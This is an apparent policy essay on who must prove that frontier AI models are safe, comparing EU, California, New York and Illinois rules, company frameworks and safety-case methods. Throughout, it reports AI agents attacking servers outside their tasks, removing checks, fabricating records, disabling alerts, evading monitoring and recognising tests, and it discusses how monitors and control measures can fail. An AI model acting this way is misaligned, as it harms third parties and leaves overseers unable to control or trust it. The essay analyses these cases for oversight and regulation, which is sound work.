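Some critics think the alarming results prove less than they seem to. In its July incident, AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the filters that normally block hacking. Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that they then attacked real targets. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried* similarly argues that such tests usually set up a path for an attack.

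AISI replies that the behaviour deserves attention because it was possible, sustained and new. OpenAI adds that the instructions identified the networks the agents were supposed to attack and listed several systems as out of scope. The criticism is still a good reason not to use the 19 cases to predict what will happen with ordinary users, whose models run with the filters on. OpenAI's retrospective tests suggest that its public safeguards would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. However, the agents in that attack were running inside OpenAI without those safeguards, so a company's internal use of its models may be more dangerous than its public products.

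Another possibility is that models attack only because they have recognised a simulation. AISI considers this the main limitation of its Astra results, and the possibility of a simulation often came up in Astra's reasoning. If Astra attacked only when it correctly identified a simulation, the 29.2 percent figure would be much weaker evidence of danger. But in earlier incidents, other companies' models wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before they attacked. A model that makes this mistake is dangerous even if it would never knowingly attack a real target.

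Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned in September that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The Hugging Face attack supports part of this forecast, because the agents escaped from a test and compromised another company's servers. But the attack lasted only two and a half days, and a takeover would require agents to keep control of a vast number of systems while people tried to remove them. AISI's test on Zero Energy did not show whether a model can evade a capable security team, so its results are not evidence that agents could keep that control.

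## What must AI developers show today, and to whom?

In the European Union, the developer of a highly capable AI model must assess and reduce the model's risks. A developer that follows the official code must also show the European Commission why it considers the remaining risks acceptable. Laws in California, New York and Illinois mostly require developers to publish a safety plan and follow it, without specifying how safe a model must be. Companies' own policies can be stricter, but the companies can change them.

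### Which models the EU covers

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, a copy of the law on the campaign group's website, defines this as risk that is specific to the most capable models and could significantly affect the EU market, either through the models' reach or through foreseeable harm to health, safety, rights or society.

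The law firm Steptoe explains in *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable* that the Act presumes a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of computer arithmetic). Under Article 52, the developer can rebut the presumption by arguing that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can reject arguments that lack support. For a model below that threshold, the Commission has to make the case for designating it, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel.

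The amount of computing used to train a model is a crude guide to its danger, but a developer can calculate it before anyone tests the model. The duties therefore start without proof of a hazard, much as a pipeline rule can require tests of every seam of a certain type.

### What a developer must conclude before release

The Act requires developers of these models to evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and tampering. It does not set an acceptable level of risk. Independent experts wrote a Code of Practice to fill in the details, and the European Commission describes it as a voluntary way to demonstrate compliance.

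*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires developers who sign it to define measurable risk tiers, based mainly on what a model can do. The developer must explain how it will use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and must add a safety margin to allow for test errors, later improvements in the model and safeguards that fail. It may develop, sell or use the model only if it concludes the risks are acceptable. Otherwise it must reduce them and assess the model again, and it may have to withdraw a model already on sale.

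Suppose a developer considers a model too dangerous to release if it breaks into a certain test network in more than 10 percent of attempts. The model succeeds in 5 of 100 attempts. A model with a true success rate of 10 percent would succeed 5 or fewer times about 6 percent of the time, so the result narrowly misses the usual 95 percent confidence standard for showing that the true rate is below 10 percent. Fifty successes in 1,000 attempts would be much stronger evidence.

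The Code requires more of developers than was required of ExxonMobil in the Pegasus case, where the company's duty was to consider the risk. A developer that signs the Code must conclude that the risk is acceptable before it can proceed, but it also decides what level of risk is acceptable. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the developer must at least set that level in advance. This makes it harder to change the question after seeing the results, as the US nuclear regulator's staff did at Davis-Besse. The developer can still revise its framework if it records and explains the change.

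Before a model goes on sale, the developer must write a report that justifies its conclusion in detail and states the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. The report must include at least five random samples from each relevant test, so that officials can see some of the raw evidence. The Code does not require the Commission's approval before release, so a developer can sell a model before anyone in government has accepted its argument.

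Independent evaluators must normally test the model as well. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* allows a developer to skip this if it shows that the model is similarly safe to one that already complies, or if it cannot find a qualified evaluator. The second exception could become important if there are few qualified evaluators, because more developers could then skip independent testing.

Developers don't have to sign the Code. Under *Article 55*, those who follow neither an approved code nor a European standard must demonstrate another adequate way of complying, which the Commission then assesses. Following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, according to the Code's own text as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*.

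### What the Commission must show after release

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Articles 91 to 93 of the Act let it demand documents from a developer. If those are not enough, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so. It can then call on the developer to comply with the Act, reduce the risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

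At this stage, more of the burden falls on the regulator. The Commission can require measures against a systemic risk only if its evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern", though it does not have to prove that harm will follow. As with chemicals under the REACH regulation, a model does not automatically come off the market while officials investigate.

The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is more, if it finds that the developer broke the rules intentionally or negligently. It can impose the same fine on a developer that ignores a required measure. Under US pesticide law, the manufacturer loses if the evidence is evenly balanced, but the AI Act has no equivalent rule. If a dispute reached the EU's courts, the outcome would depend heavily on how closely the judges reviewed the Commission's technical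 judgement.

### The safety test that California rejected

California's legislature passed a more direct safety test, SB 1047, in 2024. An early version of the bill required developers to provide "reasonable assurance" that a large model did not pose an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. That wording put the burden of proof on the developer and resembles the nuclear standard in the Davis-Besse case.

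Anthropic objected in July 2024 to letting the state punish developers before any harm had occurred. It argued that companies should choose their own precautions while the science was still new, and be held responsible if those precautions failed. In August, Senator Scott Wiener amended his bill to replace "reasonable assurance" with a duty to take reasonable care, and to narrow the Attorney General's power to sue before harm occurred. The final bill still prohibited releasing a covered model if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

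The argument for waiting has some merit when nobody knows which precautions work. It is much weaker when the harm could be mass casualties, because a company may be unable to pay the damages.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in a risky setting. He thought the bill could give the public a false sense of security.

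Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as following a stricter version. SB 53 also covers only very large models, using the same threshold of 10^26 computing operations, so Newsom's objection to regulating by size cannot fully explain why he accepted one bill and not the other. A more important difference is that SB 53 has no test of unreasonable risk.

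### A duty to publish a plan and follow it

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies its main duties to frontier AI developers with annual revenue above $500 million (text in GovBuddy, *SB 53*, 2025). They must publish a framework describing how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that their models will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evading human control.

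Most of the duties are to publish or report:

- Before or at release, the developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results.
- About every three months, it must send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from using models inside the company.
- It must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

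The duty closest to a safety requirement is for developers to comply with their own frameworks. A developer that promises not to release a model above a certain threshold breaks the law if it releases one anyway. But the law does not set the threshold, so a cautious developer takes on a stricter legal duty than a careless one. A developer can also raise its threshold by publishing the new framework and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

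The Attorney General enforces the law by suing and has the burden of showing a violation. The law bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that sincerely and reasonably concludes that its model is safe would therefore not break this rule if it turned out to be wrong. ExxonMobil benefited from similar reasoning about its broken seams.

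The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company that the main duties cover. In the EU, a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue could face a fine of up to $600 million.

SB 53 shifts the burden of proof to the developer only when an employee claims retaliation for reporting a danger. The employee must first show that the report more likely than not contributed to the retaliation. The developer must then show by clear and convincing evidence, a stricter standard, that it would have acted the same way without the report. The law does not require comparable proof that a model is safe.

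The reporting rules could also miss many precursors. A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The main exception is when a model, outside a test designed to produce such behaviour, deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. An agent that broke into another company's servers and exposed data might not meet either definition. Nuclear operators, by contrast, must report many faults that harmed nobody.

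New York's RAISE Act follows the same approach. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer it and can write further rules. Davis Polk, a law firm, says that both this office and the state's Attorney General can enforce parts of the law.

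Under New York's AI safety law, developers will have 72 hours to report incidents. Lawmakers dropped the earlier drafts' requirement for outside audits and lowered the fines, the policy firm MultiState reports in *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*.

### Auditors in Illinois

Illinois kept audits in its law, SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. The law uses the same core template as the California and New York laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and the audits begin on 1 January 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

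Under Illinois SB 315, a large frontier developer will have to hire an independent auditor each year. The developer must give the auditor access to everything reasonably necessary, including material it removed from its public documents, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The auditor's report must assess the developer's internal controls, identify material deviations from the law and state whether the developer has substantially complied. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted version of the report, and must give the report to the state's emergency agency and Attorney General, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026).

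This makes it harder for a developer to publish a good plan and ignore it, but the audit may not show whether the plan is adequate. DLA Piper (2026) quotes the law as requiring an audit of compliance with its section on safety frameworks. Developers write those frameworks themselves, so an auditor could correctly find that a company followed a weak one. British railway auditors had a similar problem when they checked the paperwork without asking whether the safety case was adequate.

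The audit could still help a regulator prove a violation, because an Attorney General would start with an expert's list of deviations instead of having to investigate from outside. Cooley warns developers that the reports may become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in lawsuits, and advises them to review which parts of the process legal privilege might protect. The penalty can be up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

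### Who may check the developers?

An auditor is useful only if it is competent and willing to report findings its client won't like. Illinois requires auditors to meet standards for expertise and independence, and bars their pay from depending on the result, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. California passed two laws on the subject in September 2026.

The first, SB 813, requires a state agency to develop criteria by 1 January 2028 for officially recognised "independent verification organizations". These organisations may charge the developers they assess market rates. No developer has to hire one, according to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit under the state's standards is relevant evidence but does not settle the case.

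An earlier version would have helped developers much more. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813* describes a legal presumption that could have protected developers of certified models from liability. An injured person might then have had to rebut that presumption to win a claim. Tests cannot yet rule out rare failures, so it seems wiser to treat the audit as ordinary evidence than to base that much protection on it.

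The second law, AB 1405, requires a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029 and bars unregistered auditors from offering or conducting audits for compliance with state law. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an earlier draft barred auditors from taking a job with a developer for 12 months after auditing it, whereas the final law bars them from seeking or accepting one only while they are taking part in the audit. The final law also prohibits interests that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence, but an auditor who hopes to join the developer after the audit could still have a reason to be lenient.

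Investigators' dependence on developers is already a practical problem. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI to investigate the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article by Senator Jerry McNerney's office on the state senate's website, adds that METR used a model from the same family as those in the attack. This does not show that METR's findings were wrong, but an investigator who relies on a company for money, computing and access may be unable to continue if the company withdraws them.

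### Promises to the White House

McNerney, who wrote SB 813, argued in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* that California had to lead because Washington was "unable or unwilling" to assess the risks. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a voluntary accord. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

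The accord is not legally enforceable, so a company that breaks its promise faces criticism but no penalty under the accord. Gizmodo reports that Trump has since put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force". His appointment gives the government someone to follow up on the promises, but it does not place a burden of proof on the companies.

### Companies as their own judges

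Developers also have policies on when they may train or release a model. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (November 2025) compared such policies with the Code's rule that developers proceed only if risks are acceptable. It listed frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, but none from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

Anthropic had pledged in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It rewrote the policy in February 2026 and dropped that pledge, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Under the new version, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The policy relies instead on published risk reports and plans for future safeguards.

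The change is defensible because one company's pause might only let a less careful rival move ahead. But a rival's progress is not evidence that Anthropic's own model is safe. The EU's Code has no such exception, so a developer that signs it still has to find the risks acceptable before proceeding.

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model that reaches the "High" danger level must have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm before it can be released. A model that reaches the "Critical" level needs safeguards during development too. An internal group reviews the evidence, and OpenAI's leaders make the decision. The company may relax its requirements if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI planned to rewrite its safety rules after the Hugging Face attack.

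In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. The lack of reliable evidence that it would do so was enough for OpenAI to stop the release, before any customer was harmed and without proof that one would be. A rule that put the burden of proof on the developer would also have stopped it.

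OpenAI's decision to delay the model's release shows that a developer can act on test results even when doing so is costly. But OpenAI chose the tests, judged the results and could have decided differently. A single reported case also cannot show how often developers find similar problems and release the model anyway.

### When someone sues after harm

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it counts software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person must prove the damage, the defect and the link between them. That would be difficult without access to the model or its test results, so Articles 9 and 10 ease the burden in several ways.

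If a claimant presents enough facts to make the claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that its product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage, or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court must presume a defect, a causal link or both if the claimant shows that they are likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

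A developer's test results could therefore matter long after release. If a model deleted a family's photographs and its developer had recorded the same behaviour in tests, a court could order the developer to hand over those records. The developer might argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That defence would be hard to sustain if testers had already found the hazard. Avoiding testing would not help much either, because the defence depends on what could have been discovered rather than on what the company knew.

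The directive lets individuals claim only for death, injury, damaged property, and destroyed or corrupted data, and it excludes property and data used only for work. A company could not use it to claim compensation if an AI agent broke into its servers.

### One model under each set of rules

Suppose a large American developer finds that its new model attacks computers outside its assigned task in 5 percent of test runs. The model has not hurt anyone, and the company wants to sell it in Europe and the United States. The table shows what each set of rules would require.

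| Rules | Trigger | What must be shown | How strongly | Who judges | If the showing fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | Over 10^25 operations, or designation | The developer shows that systemic risks are acceptable | Detailed justification with a safety margin, but no set probability | The developer, then the Commission | No release under the Code; possible restriction, recall or fine |
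| California SB 53 | Over 10^26 operations; main duties above $500 million in revenue | The developer publishes a framework and follows it | No standard for the model's safety | A court, if the Attorney General sues | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Large frontier models developed or operated in New York | Similar plans and reports | No standard for the model's safety | State office and Attorney General | Civil penalties |
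| Illinois SB 315, from 2027 | Same thresholds as SB 53 | Similar plans and reports, plus a yearly audit from 2028 | Substantial compliance, for the audit | Auditor, then Attorney General | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| California SB 813 | The developer chooses to hire a verifier | Whatever the audit covers | The verifier's standard | Verifier | No penalty under SB 813 |
| White House accord | The company signs | Internal controls and outside auditing | No legal standard | Auditor and board committee | No legal penalty |
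| OpenAI's framework, April 2025 | The model reaches High or Critical | Safeguards sufficiently reduce severe risks | OpenAI's judgement | OpenAI's leaders | Delay or more safeguards |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Someone suffers damage | The claimant shows damage, defect and cause, with help from presumptions | Likely, in complex cases | Court | The claim fails, or the company pays if it cannot rebut a presumption |

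Under the EU's Code, the developer would have to explain why 5 percent was acceptable, or reduce it before release. In California, it would have to publish a summary of its assessment if the behaviour was relevant to catastrophic risk. If its framework allowed the release and its statements were honest, the Attorney General could not use SB 53 to stop the release just because 5 percent seemed too high. From 2028, an auditor in Illinois could check whether the developer had followed its own framework, but might have no legal basis for objecting to the 5 percent figure.

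## What would an AI developer have to show, and can it be shown?

An AI developer would have to show that a particular risk from a particular model, used with specified tools and safeguards, is below a set limit. Developers can already show this for frequent, minor failures, because they can run enough tests to count them, but they cannot yet show it for rare, severe failures, especially if the model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

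### A limit for each risk

*Affirmative safety* (2024), a paper by Wasil and colleagues, was an early attempt to describe such a burden. A regulator would list the main risks to society and set an acceptable probability for each. Developers would have to show evidence that their training and release practices keep each risk below its limit. The paper's illustrative limits are 1 in 100,000 for biological weapons made with AI and for a widespread loss of control, and 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock.

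A regulator would also have to decide what each limit applies to. If 1 in 100,000 applied to each new model and the industry released 50 models a year, the combined risk could reach 1 in 2,000 a year. But even a rough limit set by a regulator would be stricter in one way than the EU's Code of Practice, which lets developers decide what risk is acceptable.

Wasil and colleagues describe three kinds of technical evidence. Behavioural evidence comes from a model's outputs, cognitive evidence from its internal workings, and developmental evidence from how the developer trained it. They also include evidence about the developer itself, such as its security and emergency plans.

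Cognitive evidence matters because two models can give the same answers for different reasons. The paper proposes training one model to always follow instructions and another to follow them only when it infers that someone is watching closely. The developer would have to tell them apart on inputs where their outputs are identical, using only tools that examine their internals. The test would show how far to trust those tools, much as pipeline engineers measure how often an inspection tool finds a known crack. In 2024 the paper reported no case in which research on models' detailed workings had meaningfully strengthened a safety argument.

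Later work has mostly used the term "safety case". *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop, as well as to release. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties a safety case to a given context. This matters for AI because a good case for a model that answers questions does little to show that the same model is safe with a company's passwords and access to the internet.

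### Before a training run continues

OpenAI adopted some of these ideas after its agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and a grader rewards good results. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of ability, which makes it hard to write safety cases as rigorous as those for aircraft or reactors.

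*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, describes how OpenAI reviews the case for a training run. A second employee looks for flaws in the case, independently estimates the risk and writes a dissent, and the training team must respond. The reviewers who have to be convinced include a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can stop the run. If someone later finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security vulnerability, OpenAI must start a plan to pause every affected run.

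The individual veto in OpenAI's guidelines puts a real burden on the training team, which would have to convince every reviewer. At Davis-Besse, by contrast, three staff members who preferred a shutdown order went along with the majority. However, all the reviewers work for OpenAI, and the company can change the procedure.

The September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes further safety reviews before staff use a model for practical work and before customers get it.

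OpenAI resumed training its most advanced models on 1 October, three days after publishing the guidelines, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). During the pause, teams of AI agents tried to break out of their restricted environments, and OpenAI fixed the flaws they found. These attempts are better evidence of containment than a written argument alone, but OpenAI itself decided that the evidence was sufficient.

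### Four claims and their weakest link

Apollo Research agreed in November 2026 to spend four months at OpenAI assessing whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the four claims that Apollo will assess. The assessment is only planned, but the claims together outline the argument that a finished safety case would need.

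The first claim is that training did not incentivise subversion. Training can do so by accident, for example if a grader gives full marks to an agent that passed a test by disabling it. OpenAI uses agents and staff to look for such faults, and Apollo will have access to relevant training data and records of training changes. A review that finds no faults would be useful evidence, but reviewers can miss faulty tasks, and a model may learn a bad habit from a task that looked harmless.

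The second claim is that strong tests do not elicit subversion, even when testers try to provoke it. OpenAI gives "auditor" agents large amounts of computing power to try to provoke subversion. The agents change a task, watch how the model responds and adapt their next attempt. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that auditors have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, and fabricating records without telling the user. Whether these cases contradict the claim depends on how Apollo defines subversion. A broad definition would include them, but if the definition covers only models that mean to oppose their developers, someone would have to judge what a model was trying to do.

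The third claim is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. This could be true of the actions OpenAI monitored but not of the rest. The research groups METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI said it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but that the two groups had not verified the fixes. In another case, an agent disabled security alerts because it interpreted an instruction not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, as applying to them. This looks more like a misunderstanding than subversion, but it still left OpenAI without the alerts.

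The fourth claim is that the reasoning behind subversion would be detectable. The case is most vulnerable here because much of the evidence for the second and third claims depends on this one. The system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that the model was better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests at evading monitoring of its written reasoning, and that it showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested.

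As with the search for fatigue in the Pegasus pipeline, finding nothing is weak evidence of safety if the search would usually miss the danger. If engineers initially think there is a 20 percent chance that a model is subversive, a clean result lowers that estimate to about 2 percent when their tests and monitors catch 90 percent of subversive models, but only to 15 percent when they catch 30 percent. Repeating the tests would hardly help if a subversive model can evade all of them with the same kind of hidden reasoning.

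Outsiders may also have trouble checking Apollo's conclusions. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, though not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired, and who were in a dispute with the company, argued that these conditions make it easy for OpenAI to hide things. The terms give their criticism some support. However, Apollo can report when OpenAI refuses to confirm something, which at least lets readers know that evidence is missing.

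### A pipeline rule for AI agents

A regulator could start with a single known hazard, as pipeline rules do with weak seams. One such hazard is an agent that sometimes acts outside its authorised scope, for example by attacking a server that its task did not include. In a related problem, GPT-6.1 Astra would push ahead without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools when this might be unsafe, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

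| Step | Pipeline with a weak seam | Agent that exceeds its scope |
|---|---|---|
| Presumption | A seam failure in similar pipe means the operator must check this one | One confirmed case, in a test or in use, counts against every model built on the same base |
| Accepted test | Water pressure at 1.25 times the MAOP or more | Approved tasks, harder than the planned use, with a maximum failure rate |
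| Retest | Before the weakest remaining flaw could fail | Before any new model, tool or permission, and at least every three months |
| Immediate limits | Lower the pressure or repair the pipe | Pause the agent or remove its tools if nobody can clear a serious alert within 30 minutes |

Developers already have the evidence needed to trigger the presumption, because their tests and monitors have recorded many such actions. But they lack a good definition of a model type. Pipes that a factory made the same way in the same decade tend to have similar seams, while related models can differ sharply. For example, GPT-6.1 Astra was less honest with users than GPT-6 Astra and worse at staying within its scope.

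A developer should therefore be able to rebut the presumption by testing the model in question, but not by citing an earlier model's good record. OpenAI hopes to build future GPT-6 models on the same base as GPT-6.1 Astra, but under this rule each would still need its own tests.

Mowshowitz argues that an attempt should count as an incident even if a safeguard stops it or the model gives up. That would suit the presumption well, because a blocked attack shows that the model was prone to attacking, even though the safeguard worked that time. The drawback is that developers who look harder will find more attempts, but this matters less if an incident leads to another test instead of a ban.

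### What 3,000 clean tests would show

Suppose the approved test consists of 3,000 different tasks, and the agent stays within its scope in all of them. By the rule of three, its failure rate is below 0.1 percent with 95 percent confidence. If people use the agent 100 million times a day, that limit would allow up to 100,000 failures a day. The true number may be much lower, but this test cannot establish that. Lowering the limit to one failure a day would take 300 million tasks without a failure.

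AI developers have an advantage over pipeline companies here, because they can copy a model and test all the copies at once. If each test took ten minutes, 100,000 copies would finish 300 million tests in about three weeks. At $1 a test, this would cost $300 million, which only the largest developers could afford.

Writing 300 million tasks that resemble real use would be harder. If the original 3,000 tests were 30 tasks repeated 100 times each, they might provide little evidence about a 31st task. In the worst case, where a model either always or never fails a given task, they would count as only 30 tests, and the upper bound on the failure rate would be about 10 percent instead of 0.1 percent.

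The tasks also have to be long enough. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaving its scope with each action. It would do so in about 1 percent of 100-action tasks and 63 percent of 10,000-action tasks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that staff trying a model trained for long tasks saw kinds of failure that earlier tests had missed. The company paused access to the model, concluded that tests should match the length and mix of tasks in real use, and built new tests from the failures.

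### A margin without a pressure gauge

People testing AI have no equivalent of water pressure that they can raise to create a safety margin. They can give an agent a longer task, a more tempting shortcut or more powerful credentials, but, as with other software, an agent that passes a harder test may still fail an easier one.

A regulator could require a statistical margin instead. If it would tolerate a failure rate of 0.1 percent, it could ask for 6,000 tests without a failure, which would put the upper bound on the failure rate at 0.05 percent. That margin would allow for some error in the tests, but it would not be enough if the tests were nothing like real use.

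A model that recognises a test may also behave differently in it. In one study, OpenAI found that models that often reasoned about being tested respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, which is the opposite of the obvious worry that a model will behave better when tested. The tests were still useful for comparing models, because models that did better in them tended to do better in real use. The result is encouraging about models that ignore a warning in a test because they think nothing is at stake, but it is little evidence about models that hide an attack.

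Developers could reduce the gap between tests and real use by testing models on real work, as OpenAI did when it replayed its staff's tasks. But another model has to simulate the tools' responses, and mistakes in those responses can still reveal to the model being tested that it is in a test.

### Evidence about the safeguards

Since the tests alone cannot rule out 100,000 failures a day, the developer would need evidence about what happens after a failure. Suppose it could show that at most 1 in 1,000 out-of-scope actions would cause serious harm without safeguards, and that its monitors stop 99 percent of those. Then at most 100 failures a day would be dangerous, and at most one of those would get past the monitors.

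Each of these figures requires its own tests. To support the first figure, the developer could examine 3,000 out-of-scope actions and find that none was dangerous. But an agent that passed all its tests has produced no out-of-scope actions, so the developer would have to provoke them, and provoked failures may differ from those that occur on their own. To support the second figure, the developer could plant 300 dangerous actions and check that the monitors stop every one.

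Multiplying the figures also assumes that monitors stop agents' real dangerous actions as reliably as the ones testers plant. If agents tend to hide their most harmful actions, the monitors might stop only half of them, and 50 a day would get through. The planted actions should therefore include some by agents that are trying to avoid detection.

OpenAI did a small test of this kind before restoring access to its long-task model. It replayed situations in which the model had misbehaved, this time with new monitors in place. The monitors caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. This is good evidence that the monitors fixed known problems, but weaker evidence about new ones, because OpenAI had designed the improvements using the same kinds of failure.

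### When to test again

Pipeline operators can set a retest date by estimating how fast a crack grows. Nobody has measured a comparable law for AI. A model's internal settings do not wear out with time, so an unchanged model should keep the same tendencies. But its surroundings can change quickly when a developer connects it to a new tool, a customer gives it longer tasks, or users discover a new way around its safeguards.

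Changes like these are better triggers for retesting than a date. A fixed interval is still a useful backstop, because the developer may not notice when customers change how they use the model. Three months is an arbitrary choice, and regulators should adjust it if models often pass one test and then fail the next.

In practice, the developer will often replace a model before an assessment of it is finished. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is dated 17 November, less than three months after the release of GPT-6 Astra. Apollo's four-month assessment could easily outlast the newest model it examines. OpenAI acknowledges that evidence about one generation may not be enough for the next, so a developer that releases models this often needs to plan for new evidence each time. A slower release schedule would make the burden much easier to meet.

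### When to limit the agent at once

Immediate limits are the step AI developers are best prepared to take. They can pause an agent in seconds, while closing a gas pipeline can leave a town without heating. They can also remove the agent's internet access or require it to ask for approval before each risky action, much as a pipeline company can lower the pressure.

OpenAI already puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue an activity after a serious alert. Its teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The rule applies when models at least as capable as Sol use tools in training or evaluations, and whenever Astra uses tools. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds 20 percent to the computing needed to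 run the monitored models.

An agent can do a lot of damage in 30 minutes, so the most serious alerts should pause it automatically. False alarms would be a problem if each one stopped a whole service, because at 100 million uses a day, even one false alarm per 10,000 uses would mean 10,000 false alarms a day. Pausing only the affected agent would cause little disruption, and the developer could wait to shut down more of the service until it had confirmed several cases of the same kind.

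For now, the companies write these triggers and can change them. The rule also has no effect when an agent avoids setting off an alert, which the flaw that METR and Redwood found would have allowed.

### Would the burden amount to a ban?

Critics of placing the burden of proof on developers argue that nobody knows how to prove an AI model safe, so requiring proof would ban AI development. They are right about some versions of this requirement. Nobody can establish a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing control of AI by counting failures, because the first failure could be the disaster. Any such figure would depend mostly on expert judgement and models of what might happen.

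A narrower claim can be much easier to support. OpenAI now thinks frontier models should be trained without live internet access. To train a model under that condition, a developer would mainly have to show that it cannot get out, even if it would misbehave given the chance. Engineers can test this by attacking the barriers and measuring how often they hold. The developer would need more evidence before connecting the model to the internet, and still more before selling it to millions of people.

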